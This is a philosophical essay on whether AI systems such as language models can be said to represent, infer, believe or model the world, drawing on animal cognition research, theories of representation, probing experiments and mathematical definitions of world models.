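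Byrne gives an example of how two hypotheses about what an animal represents can predict different behaviour. An animal that represents cold only as an unpleasant sensation can learn to avoid the places where it felt cold. An animal that represents cold as a point on a scale from very cold to very hot can also move itself along the scale by huddling or exercising. But Byrne denies that any experiment could show whether behaviour is "cognitive" or merely "learned". He compares this to looking for a critical experiment on whether apples fall because of Newtonian or quantum mechanics. On his view, researchers can test a claim about what a particular animal represents, but they have to judge the general decision to explain behaviour through representations by its results over time. The argument from testability therefore supports specific claims, such as that Hans represented numbers, better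 than it supports the vocabulary as a whole.

### What six verbs presuppose

The table groups six common verbs by what must be true of their subject and shows how each applies to the delivery robot that stores a map and searches it for routes.

| Verb | What it presupposes | Does it apply to the map robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Represents | An internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour and can be wrong | Yes. It stores the lengths of streets |
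| Infers | Representations, and a way of deriving new ones that depends on their contents | Yes, on undemanding accounts. It works out the length of a route nobody gave it |
| Plans | A goal, and a comparison of possible actions before acting | Yes, in a narrow sense. Its designers set the goal |
| Believes | Taking something to be true, usually as part of a stable network of other beliefs and desires | Disputed |
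| Wants | Goals that belong to the subject in some stronger sense than an instruction does | Doubtful |
| Fears | In ordinary use, a feeling, and something that matters to the subject | No |

"Represents" has the fewest human associations of the six. English speakers say that a printed map represents a city, and nobody takes this to mean that the map has a mind. "Infers", the other half of the definition of thinking, has more, because in ordinary speech only thinkers infer anything. Millière and Buckner describe an influential account by Paul Boghossian on which a person infers a conclusion only if they take their premises to justify it. Less demanding accounts, designed to include animals without language, allow inference over mental maps by rules of thumb. How much "infers" implies about a mind therefore depends on which account is used. Freire and colleagues list "reasoning" among the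 borrowed words that can mislead people about AI.

Saying that a system "plans" also attributes a goal to it, but having a goal requires less than having a desire. As Millière and Buckner report, Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. He requires more for desires, including that the system use its goals in practical reasoning and learn a coherent set of them. Most agents built on language models don't meet these further requirements because their designers specified their goals.

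"Believes" is the hardest verb to classify. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that language models have internal representations, but they consider it debatable whether these amount to the kind of beliefs that combine with desires to explain action. Someone can therefore accept that a model represents Paris as the capital of France and still doubt that it believes this.

### The precedent of animal psychology

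Psychologists argued for more than a century about applying the same words to animals. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's, described scorpions that attempted suicide and foxes that sought revenge after a failed hunt. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan responded to such stories with what became known as Morgan's canon, the rule that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. If a dog could have learned to open a gate by trial and error, for example, its success is no evidence that it understands latches. *Are They Really Trying to Save Their Buddy?*, an article on animals that help one another, quotes the canon in connection with Clever Hans.

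The behaviourists went further than Morgan's canon, which allows mental explanations once simpler ones have failed. In 1913 John Watson called on psychologists to stop referring to consciousness and treating mental states as observable. B. F. Skinner later studied rats pressing levers for food, and expected rats and people to differ only in complexity and verbal behaviour. This approach made experiments more rigorous but, according to Asterisk, it also made complicated behaviour hard to notice and harder to explain. In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in a scathing review that Skinner's methods could not account for language, and psychologists increasingly returned to mental representations and operations on them.

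De Waal uses Georgia, a chimpanzee at the research centre where he worked, to illustrate what the behaviourists missed. When she saw visitors coming, she would fill her mouth with water, mingle with the other chimpanzees, wait for minutes if necessary, and then spray the visitors. A behaviourist would say that the surprise of earlier victims had rewarded her for spraying, and that she was not "up to" anything. But once, when de Waal looked her in the eye, pointed at her and told her in Dutch that he had seen her, she stepped back and swallowed the water. He complains of a double standard, since few researchers would explain a human prankster's behaviour purely by reward and punishment. He coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to the human-like characteristics of animals or the animal-like characteristics of humans.

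*Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* quotes researchers on both sides of the dispute over anthropomorphism. Donald Griffin charged that accusations of anthropomorphism beg the question because they assume that the disputed ability is uniquely human. John Kennedy wrote a whole book against anthropomorphism and blamed it for part of a "malaise" in the study of animal behaviour. Griffin is right that calling a hypothesis anthropomorphic is not evidence against it, but the hypothesis still needs evidence in its favour, and Romanes's vengeful foxes show why Kennedy was worried.

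Only part of de Waal's reasoning applies to machines. He argues that when two closely related species act alike, the simplest explanation is that their mental processes are alike too. Language models share no ancestors with people, and their training on human writing is an obvious alternative explanation for why their output resembles it. However, de Waal also uses human-like descriptions as a source of hypotheses, and this method does not depend on kinship. For example, researchers who suspect that chimpanzees give false alarms to distract others from stolen food can work out what would demonstrate deception, then look for it.

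Animal research also shows that tests that suit only humans can mislead. Gibbons at first seemed unable to use tools, because they ignored tools that experimenters had laid on the ground. Their hands are good for swinging through trees but make it hard to pick things up from a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily.

Comparative psychologists eventually found a working definition of cognition that does not mention humans. Sara Shettleworth's definition covers every mechanism that animals use to take in information from their surroundings, process it, store it and act on it, including perception, learning, memory and decision-making. *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?*, a systematic review of research on non-human animals, adopts her definition, and *The cognitive cell* extends it to bacteria. Byrne defines cognition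 similarly and adds that the processes need not be conscious.

Such neutrality makes the definition broad. Lars Chittka, who studies bees and also contributed to *What is cognition?*, complains that all-inclusive definitions let people claim that plants have cognition when the evidence shows only that they process information. He would reserve the word for something closer to thinking, such as producing new information by combining what an animal learned on separate occasions. The map robot does this when it works out a detour, while a bacterium that swims towards food may not. Shettleworth's definition is therefore too broad to define thinking, but it shows that a science can work with a definition of a mental term that doesn't use humans as the standard. Defining thinking as representation and reasoning is an attempt to avoid a human standard with a narrower definition.

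### Warnings and replacements in AI

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", the practice of naming parts of a program after mental faculties. As Freire and colleagues explain, a programmer who labels a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to feel that the program understands, when it does not. The obvious remedy is to replace the label with an arbitrary one and see whether the procedure's behaviour would still persuade anybody that it understands. "Represent" and "reason" can mislead in the same way, since a programmer can label a procedure REASON as easily as UNDERSTAND. Their advantage is that someone who has defined them by role knows what to look for without the label. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) traces similar criticism to Edsger Dijkstra, who warned in 1985 that anthropomorphic terms mislead when people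 lose control over their human connotations.

The same paper cites the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who has urged caution about saying that language models "know" or "believe" things. He argues that when a model correctly answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda, the bare model is only predicting which words are likely to come next, which is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. He accepts that a model contains or encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but nobody literally thinks that an encyclopedia knows geography. For him, belief in the full sense requires being able to check claims against the world and revise them. The word "belief" becomes less misleading when a model is part of a larger system that can consult outside sources, as many chatbots now do by searching the web.

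Shanahan finds it harder to decide whether language models reason, because logical inference doesn't depend on content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whether or not these words mean anything. A system's lack of contact with the world therefore doesn't rule out saying that it reasons in this formal sense, though Shanahan still advises discretion. His caution about belief applies more directly to the definition's other requirement, that a system represent the world and not just manipulate symbols correctly.

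Chalmers suggests describing AI systems in terms of "generalized propositional attitudes" instead of beliefs and desires. Philosophers call states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as believing or hoping that it will rain. Chalmers thinks researchers need something like them to understand AI systems, because knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. But beliefs and desires are usually thought to require a mind, and whether AI systems have minds is controversial. Generalized propositional attitudes play similar roles without that requirement. A system can have models in place of beliefs, goals in place of desires, and probabilities in place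 of degrees of confidence.

These attitudes need not resemble sentences either. Chalmers includes a mouse's map-like representation of places and a bee's sensing of its surroundings, because both can be right or wrong about the world. He also includes a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. McCarthy had credited thermostats with beliefs, but Chalmers's version avoids that claim. He leaves whether AI systems have genuine beliefs and desires to a separate project, and expects disputes about it to be at least partly about the meaning of words.

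A stipulation like this is easy to abuse. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) accuses AI researchers of relying on the everyday associations of psychological words while hedging about what the words commit them to. It quotes researchers who use terms such as "thought", "metacognition" and "deception" for language models but disclaim any implication of consciousness or human-like mechanisms. Chalmers is less open to this charge because he changes the words as well as their definitions, but "goal" and "model" have everyday associations too. For example, a researcher who has shown only that a system has a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one can't conclude that the system would mind being switched off.

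## When does an internal state represent something in the world?

Chalmers's thermostat represents the temperature, but a stone warming in the sun presumably does not, although its internal state also varies with the temperature. On most current accounts, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing or mirrors its structure, if the system uses it for that reason, and if its function is to carry that information or mirror that structure, which makes error possible. Philosophers try to state these conditions without relying on anything that already has meaning, because the account would otherwise be circular (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). A printed map gets its meaning from the people who read it, but a rat's internal map has no reader, so its meaning has to be explained another way.

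### Carrying information

*Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes a stone called the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree in the gardens of an Australian club. A sign beside it explains that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it is swinging it is windy. The joke works because the rock does carry information about the weather. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske defined this relation strictly. On his definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state carries the information that *p* if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of *p* is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make *p* more probable.

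Researchers often measure information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This quantity, mutual information, is *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If it rains half the time, the uncertainty about rain is one bit. A rock that was wet exactly when it rained would carry the whole bit. If the rock's state matched the weather only nine times in ten, whether the rock was wet or dry, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the rock would carry about 0.53 bits.

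Carrying information is not enough for representation, because information is too common. A rock expands slightly in the heat, so it carries information about the temperature, even if nobody reads it. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the rain carries as much information about the rock as the rock does about the rain, yet nobody thinks the rain represents the rock. Finally, a representation must be capable of being wrong, but on Dretske's strict definition a state cannot carry false information. If a sprinkler sometimes wets the rock, then a wet rock does not carry the information that it is raining.

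### Being used

For an internal state to represent something, the system must also use the information the state carries. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates by the map uses its information about the streets, but someone who soaks up spilled milk with it does not. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but a traveller's route does not depend on that, so for the traveller the map represents the streets and not the printer's stock of ink.

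A researcher can test whether a system uses a state in this way by changing the state and seeing whether behaviour changes as expected from the state's supposed content. Deleting a street from the map robot's memory should make the robot avoid that street. If the robot spun on the spot instead, the experiment would show that the entry affects behaviour, but not that the robot uses it as information about a street.

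### Having a function

Suppose a state in a frog's brain makes the frog snap its tongue. Flies usually cause the state, but occasionally a bee does. We would naturally say that the state represents a fly, and that the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a bee. But as Millière and Buckner explain, a theory that defines what a state represents only by its causes cannot account for this mistake. Both flies and bees cause the state, so it would have to represent "fly or bee", and the frog would be right every time. Considering how the frog uses the state does not help, because the frog snaps at both. Any apparent error could be explained away like this, by adding its cause to what the state represents.

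Teleosemantics, a family of theories, solves the problem by appealing to what the state is supposed to do. This function need not come from anyone's intentions. A heart makes noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. On this view, the frog's state has the function of indicating flies because it helped the frog's ancestors catch them. When a bee triggers the state, it fails to perform that function and misrepresents the bee as a fly. Learning can also give a state its function. According to Dretske, a state represents what it carried information about when the subject finished learning to use it, so it can be wrong later.

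A state can represent something even if it is wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may often register a predator where there is none, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. The animal's state still represents a predator because it has the function of indicating one.

A mistaken representation is also different from a misused one. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, considers someone who tries to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon. They will get lost, but the map is not wrong about Brussels, because it does not represent Brussels.

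Selection may still leave the content of an internal state vague. Where frogs evolved, nearly every fly was also food and a small, dark, moving thing. Natural selection favoured frogs that caught such things, but it is not obvious whether the frog's internal state represents a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. If it represents a small, dark, moving thing, a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Müller regards fixing the function precisely enough to yield one content as a major difficulty for these theories.

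Yetman requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances. The behaviour does not have to succeed, and he does not require that the representation be capable of error. Someone who always lines up a map of Toronto back to front will consistently get lost, but it would be odd to say that they have no map. This is a good argument against equating representation with success. However, the mistake in the example lies in how the person uses an accurate map, so it does not show that something could represent the streets without being able to misrepresent them.

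### Sharing structure

Many representations, like maps, work by having the same structure as the thing they represent. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes the best-known biological example, the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to one another and tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the places. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network while the rat is standing still to find the shortest way to a goal. The cells need not lie next to one another in the brain, because only the pattern of relations has to match.

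The map robot's success, for example, depends on such a pattern. If someone doubled every length in its memory, it would choose the same routes, because the choice depends only on how the lengths compare. But if someone swapped the stored lengths of the street from the depot to A (200 metres) and the street from B to the house (350 metres), the robot would go through B and drive 600 metres instead of 500.

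Structural correspondence, like information, is too common to be enough for representation, because some correspondence exists between almost any two things with enough parts. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success at a task depends on it. He warns that a match between a model's activations and the world might be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else. In a 2021 study, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in language models with a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. They found a modest but statistically significant match, in which words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. But Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that words for similar colours, such as "red" and "orange", may also occur together more often in writing. If so, the models may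 be exploiting a pattern in how people use the words, and the match with the colours themselves may be a by-product.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines these ideas in an influential 2018 account. A state can represent something either by correlating with it or by sharing its structure. In both cases, that relation must help explain how the system performs a task, and evolution or learning must have made the performance stable.

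### Testing for singular and plural

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns the requirements of information, use and possible error into tests on a language model. In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", a model that gets the grammar right will give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "wave", because "children" is plural. The hypothesis is that the activations at some layer of the network represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

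The researcher first checks whether the activations carry the information. She runs many sentences through the model, records the activations at that layer and labels each sentence "singular" or "plural". Then she trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and tests it on new sentences. The probe's average loss puts a lower limit on the information. If *Z* is the subject's grammatical number, *h* the activations and *L* the average loss in bits, then *I*(*Z*; *h*) is at least *H*(*Z*) − *L*. For example, if singular and plural subjects are equally common and the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits out of a possible one.

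Harding recommends simple probes because the probe stands in for how the later layers might read the information. A very elaborate probe might compute whether the subject is singular or plural from traces of the individual words, even if nothing in the network could do the same.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, the researcher edits the activations so that probes can no longer tell singular from plural, then lets the model finish its computation. Suppose that before the edit, the model gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent after the words "The man with the children". If it was using the information, the two probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. Other kinds of errors would not be evidence of this. For example, if the model switched to 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were", the edit would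 have changed the tense but not the preference for a singular verb.

The edit can also produce the expected result for another reason. The same activations may carry information about which words belong together, and if the edit damages that information, the model may fail to identify the verb's subject. Harding suggests training probes for other properties and checking that the edit barely changes their predictions. Researchers can also compare the edit with random edits of the same size, or try it on sentences where number should make no difference. For instance, "waved" has the same form after a singular and a plural subject, so removing information about number should not make the model worse at predicting it. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues erased information about number from a language model in 2022, its subject–verb agreement got worse.

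The last test looks for misrepresentation. The researcher finds a sentence with a singular subject where the model wrongly prefers the plural verb, and applies the probe. If the probe reads "singular", the mistake probably arose later in the network. If it reads "plural", she edits the activations until it reads "singular", again changing nothing else. If the model then switches from "wave" to "waves", that is good evidence that the mistake came from an internal state that misrepresented the subject as plural. A model with no representation of number would have no such state to correct.

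Experiments can only approximate these tests, because nobody can try every possible probe or check every other property. Harding therefore treats the evidence as a matter of degree.

### What the tests leave open

These tests may not settle what a state has the function of representing, even if it passes all of them. For example, a researcher running them on the frog might label her recordings "fly" or "no fly" and train a probe that is nearly always right because bees are rare. When a bee comes past, the probe reads "fly". She edits the state, the frog doesn't snap at the bee, and she concludes that she has corrected an error. A colleague who labelled the same recordings "fly or bee" would see no error in the original state and would say that the edit had introduced one. Both have done the experiment properly, but its results can't settle their disagreement about which state would be correct.

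Harding deals with this by specifying the task in advance, so every claim about representation is relative to that task. This is reasonable for explaining why a model chose the wrong verb, but it does not show that the state would represent anything if nobody had specified a task. Millière and Buckner conclude that the last test is meaningful only if some theory of function provides the standard of correctness.

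Training plausibly gives some internal states the function of tracking grammatical number. A model that fails to track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural predicts the wrong verb form, so learning to predict text favours states that track it. But grammatical number is a feature of sentences, and the definition of thinking refers to representing the world.

### Can training on text supply the function?

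The case against saying that a language model's internal states represent the world is based on its training, which rewards predicting text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

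Bender and Koller's story is about a lack of contact with things such as coconuts. In 2021, Patrick Butlin raised another problem, about function. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, predicting the next token does not seem to be an objective that could give a model's states the function of representing things outside language. Suppose every text in the training data gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model that completed "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" would be doing just what its training rewarded, so it is hard to see why the state behind that answer should have the function of being right about Australia.

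Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that to represent something, a state needs both an informational link to the world and the right history, and they argue that language models can have both. The link is indirect, because models learn from text, and people write about coconuts partly because there are coconuts. But most people have only read or heard about enriched uranium, and their thoughts are still about uranium. On this view, language models are also linked to the world through testimony.

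For the history, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later training with human rankings, which often reward truthfulness. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so internal states that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's proximate function, which is still to predict the next token, from the ultimate function it fulfils by doing so, which now includes saying true things. A model that tells someone Sydney is the capital of Australia fails in that ultimate function, even if the mistake is common in its training data.

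People can only reward answers they believe are true, which is a difficulty for this argument. If the people ranking the answers all thought that Sydney was the capital, they would reward "Sydney", and the training would favour states that track human opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that selection usually works through imperfect signals. A frog's ancestors survived by catching what was mostly flies, and that was enough to give the frog's internal state its function. This reply is plausible if the people ranking answers check them against the facts, but much weaker if they reward whatever sounds right. The argument also concerns states that the later training selected, so a researcher would have to show that a particular state persisted because it contributed to true answers, and was not just left over from learning to predict text.

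In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this as their most straightforward argument. They are less sure whether predicting text alone can ever be enough. They think it is most plausible in formal domains such as board games, where tracking the position helps a model predict the next move.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that a system doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, and that having them isn't enough. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match images with captions. They see nothing in this training that would give its states the function of being right about the world, so they consider it a weaker candidate than a text-only model that people have trained to be truthful. In a robot called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for other software to carry out. Nobody trained the language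 model on whether the apple arrived, so on their account the robot's body adds nothing to what the model represents. They see better candidates in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects images, movements and successful action.

The contents of a model's states may not match human concepts. A probe with two labels, such as "true" and "false", will sort activations into those categories even if the network is tracking something people have no word for.

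Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of link to the world matters, but holds that they have not solved the problem. Ruyant asks what a whole model represents for its users, as one might ask of a city map, and answers that it represents a class of appropriate texts and not the world directly. Some of the model's internal states could still represent the world, because Ruyant's claim is about what the whole model represents for its users.

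### Thermostats and steam engines

A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also choose the internal states of any automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour, and asked what makes a language model different. The same question applies to the thermostat, which seems to meet every condition. In one common design, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The bend carries information about the temperature, the switch uses it, and the designers gave it that function. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the strip will indicate that a cold room is warm.

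We can accept that the thermostat represents the temperature, as Chalmers does, and still deny that this amounts to much, since the definition of thinking also requires reasoning and the thermostat does none. This is simpler than adding conditions for representation until the thermostat fails to meet them.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a different controller, James Watt's governor, to ask whether explanations of intelligent behaviour need representations at all. The governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed even when the load or the steam pressure changed. A programmer might measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and then adjust the steam valve. Watt instead used a spindle that turned with the engine and had two hinged arms with heavy balls at the ends. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and a linkage from the arms partly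 closed the valve. When the engine slowed down, the balls dropped and the valve opened.

In an idealised governor running steadily, the angle *θ* between each arm and the spindle satisfies cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*Ω²), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arm and Ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 39 degrees at 48 turns a minute and 57 degrees at 57 turns. The angle therefore carries information about the speed, and the valve depends on it. But van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed, because the speed and the angle continuously change each other, and equations describe this relationship completely without using the concept of representation. He proposed that much of cognition might work the same way.

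By the conditions above, the angle probably represents the engine's speed, at least when the engine is running steadily. Its function is to regulate the engine by responding to that speed, and a sticking hinge could make the angle wrong. In a lecture, Anders Søgaard considered whether his view of language models would force him to say that a governor understands. He answered that a governor perhaps has a model, but not a model of the world.

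Van Gelder's more serious suggestion is that intelligent systems could manage without representations. The governor can do so because the speed it controls acts on it at every moment. The map robot, however, has to avoid a closed street several hundred metres away. Nothing at the depot varies with the state of that street, so something inside the robot has to stand in for it. The same is true of planning for tomorrow or wondering what would have happened otherwise, which are among the clearest cases of thinking. Van Gelder's example is a good reason not to assume that every skilled action involves representations, but it is weak evidence that thinking could do without them.

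### Brooks's robots

Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots to try to show that intelligence does not need representations. Brooks, whose slogan was that "the world is its own best model", complained that earlier robots were designed to build a complete internal model of their surroundings before deciding what to do. His own robots consisted of layers of simple circuits that connected sensors to motors. In a robot called Allen, one layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and another sent it to explore distant places. The layers interacted to produce complicated behaviour without a central plan.

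Müller argues that Brooks's robots contain about as much representation as traditional ones. Brooks wrote that one of them, Allen, used an internal representation in which each sonar echo stood for a repelling force. Another, Toto, built a map as it moved and tracked its own position on it. According to Müller, Brooks was really rejecting central control, in which one part of the system gathers all the information and decides what to do.

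If Müller is right, the robots are not a counterexample to the definition of thinking, which does not require a central controller. But they show that competent behaviour is poor evidence for a detailed inner model. A visitor who watched Allen explore an office might well conclude, wrongly, that it had a floor plan.

### Ramsey's demand

The philosopher William Ramsey has the opposite worry, that researchers find representations everywhere because their standard for one is too low. In machine learning, almost any state between a network's input and its output counts as a "representation". Yetman quotes Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is becoming a theory on which anything causally relevant to the processing represents, which he calls "an utterly vacuous outlook". Ramsey requires a representation to play a role that a mere cause does not. The current in a doorbell's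 wire carries information that somebody has pressed the button, and it makes the bell ring, as its designers intended. But the bell's ringing is already explained by the button closing the circuit, and calling the current a representation of a visitor adds nothing to that explanation.

Yetman replies that we are justified in positing representations when they explain robust behaviour. A squirrel will reach a bird feeder by many routes, depending on what is in its way. Crediting the squirrel with representations of the feeder and its surroundings can explain all these routes together, while a description of only its muscles and nerves would need a separate explanation for each. The doorbell has only one route from button to bell, so there are no separate explanations for a representation to unify.

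Maps meet Ramsey's demand most easily, and Ramsey himself defends an account of representation based on structure. The map robot finds its way because its stored lengths compare as the real streets do, and any explanation of its detour through B has to mention this. A state that distinguishes singular from plural is a harder case. If its only effect were to add an "s" to the next verb, it would resemble the current in the doorbell's wire. But if the same state also led the model to write "himself" rather than "themselves" later in the sentence, and to answer "one" when asked how many people had waved, then saying that it represents a single subject would explain together several effects that a list of causes would have to explain separately.

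## Can having a model of the world be defined mathematically?

Researchers have defined having a model of the world mathematically in at least three ways. One definition depends on what an observer can read from a neural network's internal states, and another on how the network behaves after different histories. These two can give opposite answers about the same network. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) states that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition, and proposes one based on hidden variables that generate the data.

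### Reading a model from a network

The first definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They start with a world *W*, which can be almost anything, such as a living room or a crowd of people writing reviews. An observation function *α* turns the world into an input in *X*, such as a camera image or a text, and the network turns the input into an output in *Y*. They split the network at some layer into *f*₁, which turns the input into an internal state in *Z*, and *f*₂, which turns that state into the output.

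All this is true of any network. The internal state contains a world model *M* if there are also two simple functions, *φ*₁ and *g*, such that

*φ*₁ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ *α*

The small circle means "applied after". The function *φ*₁ simplifies the world directly into *M*, as a surveyor simplifies a room into a floor plan. On the right-hand side, the network observes the world and processes the input, and then *g* extracts *M* from the internal state. The equation means that both sides give the same result.

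Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's team found a single neuron whose activation predicted a review's sentiment (positive or negative) as accurately as the best systems of the time.

| Symbol | What it stands for | The sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The world | The reviewers and their feelings |
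| *α* | Observation | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| *X* | Input | The text of a review |
| *Z* | Internal state | The activations of the neurons |
| *Y* | Output | The next character |
| *M* | World model | The writer's sentiment |
| *φ*₁ | Simplifying the world | A person labels the sentiment |
| *g* | Reading the model | Looking at one neuron |

The definition requires simple functions because otherwise a researcher could choose *g* arbitrarily and call whatever it produced a model. Li and colleagues require researchers to specify in advance which functions count as simple. For *g*, these are often linear functions, which add up the activations with fixed weights. Where nobody can describe the world mathematically, the definition allows any *φ*₁ that a person can understand.

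They also accept approximate equality, since few networks compute anything perfectly. How close the match must be depends on the case, and some studies have accepted anything clearly better than chance. A rough match suggests that the model explains only part of what the network does, and that rules of thumb may explain the rest.

### Learned, emergent, causal and local models

Even with simple functions, some models that satisfy the equation are uninteresting, because the network may just have passed on what was already in its input. To exclude these, Li and colleagues call a model *learned* only if no comparably simple function could have read it directly from the input. For example, if someone records only one number at regular intervals from a system with three changing variables, a theorem of Floris Takens implies that seven successive readings usually contain a distorted but complete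 picture of the system's state. A network that seems to have computed the three variables may therefore only have kept the readings.

For language models, the main worry is that patterns in how words occur together already contain a lot of geographic information. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes that could predict places' latitude and longitude from the activations their names produce in the Llama-2 language models. They called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model". Li and colleagues reply that showing this model is learned would take more work.

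*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same data for almost 40,000 places, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors. These are lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to occur near a given word. It measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The word vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59, against about 0.9 for Llama-2. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79. Some of the clues were odd, such as the names of eastern places tending to have vectors closer to those of British spellings like "learnt".

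How often two place names occur together in text depends mainly on the distance between the places. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that this pattern is enough to give simple word vectors a map-like geometry.

Llama-2 was still considerably more precise. Half of the smallest model's predictions were within about 760 kilometres of the right place, compared with about 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors. But a high *R*² does not require a detailed map. Someone who knew only each place's country and guessed the average position of places there would score about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions put places in only a rough order. When Barenholtz left a continent out of a probe's training, the probe did worse there than guessing the average.

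This weakens the evidence that Llama-2 has a map, although Barenholtz does not conclude that it lacks one. Training must still have put the geography into the model's weights, because a language model that reads "Lyon" receives only a name, and the co-occurrences are spread over its training text. It is unclear whether learning the geography took anything more than recording which words occur together.

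A model is *emergent* if no comparably simple function could read it from the network's output. An internal state that encodes the locations of cities is not emergent if the network's task is to output those locations. The sentiment neuron is emergent, because the next character of a review rarely shows whether the writer was happy. Whether it counts as learned depends on which functions of the input it is compared with. No single character reveals the sentiment, but counting words such as "awful" and "love" predicts it fairly well.

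A *causal* model also affects the output, which rules out information that a probe can read but the network never uses. In the strictest version, the model completely determines the output, so that *f*₂ = *φ*₂ ∘ *g* for some function *φ*₂. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find such a model in ChatGPT. Their weaker version requires only that the model determine some aspect of the output that varies, since any model would "predict" an aspect that never changed. Radford's team showed that the sentiment neuron meets this weaker requirement by fixing its value while the network generated text. The network produced negative reviews when the value was zero and positive ones when it was one, so the neuron influences the sentiment of the text without determining each character.

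A looser definition allows *local* models, which satisfy the equations only for some part of the world. Finding a local model therefore doesn't show that a system models the rest of the world. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues found that a language model they had fine-tuned on descriptions of actions in a small domain represented the state of that domain, but they had no evidence that this helped explain how the model handled other text. Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

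### A ring of five cells

A small example shows what each condition requires. Suppose a counter moves around a ring of five cells numbered 0 to 4, starting on cell 0, and a step of +1 from cell 4 returns it to cell 0. A network reads a sequence of steps, each +1 or −1, and must then output whether another +1 step would bring the counter to cell 0. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when the counter is on cell 4, as it is after +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1 or after a single −1.

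Let *M* be the counter's position, written as five numbers with a 1 for the occupied cell and 0 for the others. If the network's hidden state encodes the position and *g* is linear, the basic equation requires *g* to give the right cell after every walk. A hidden state that stored only the running total of the steps would not meet this requirement. Totals of 4 and −1 both mean cell 4, but a linear function that gives the same result for both must be constant, so it would give cell 4 for every total.

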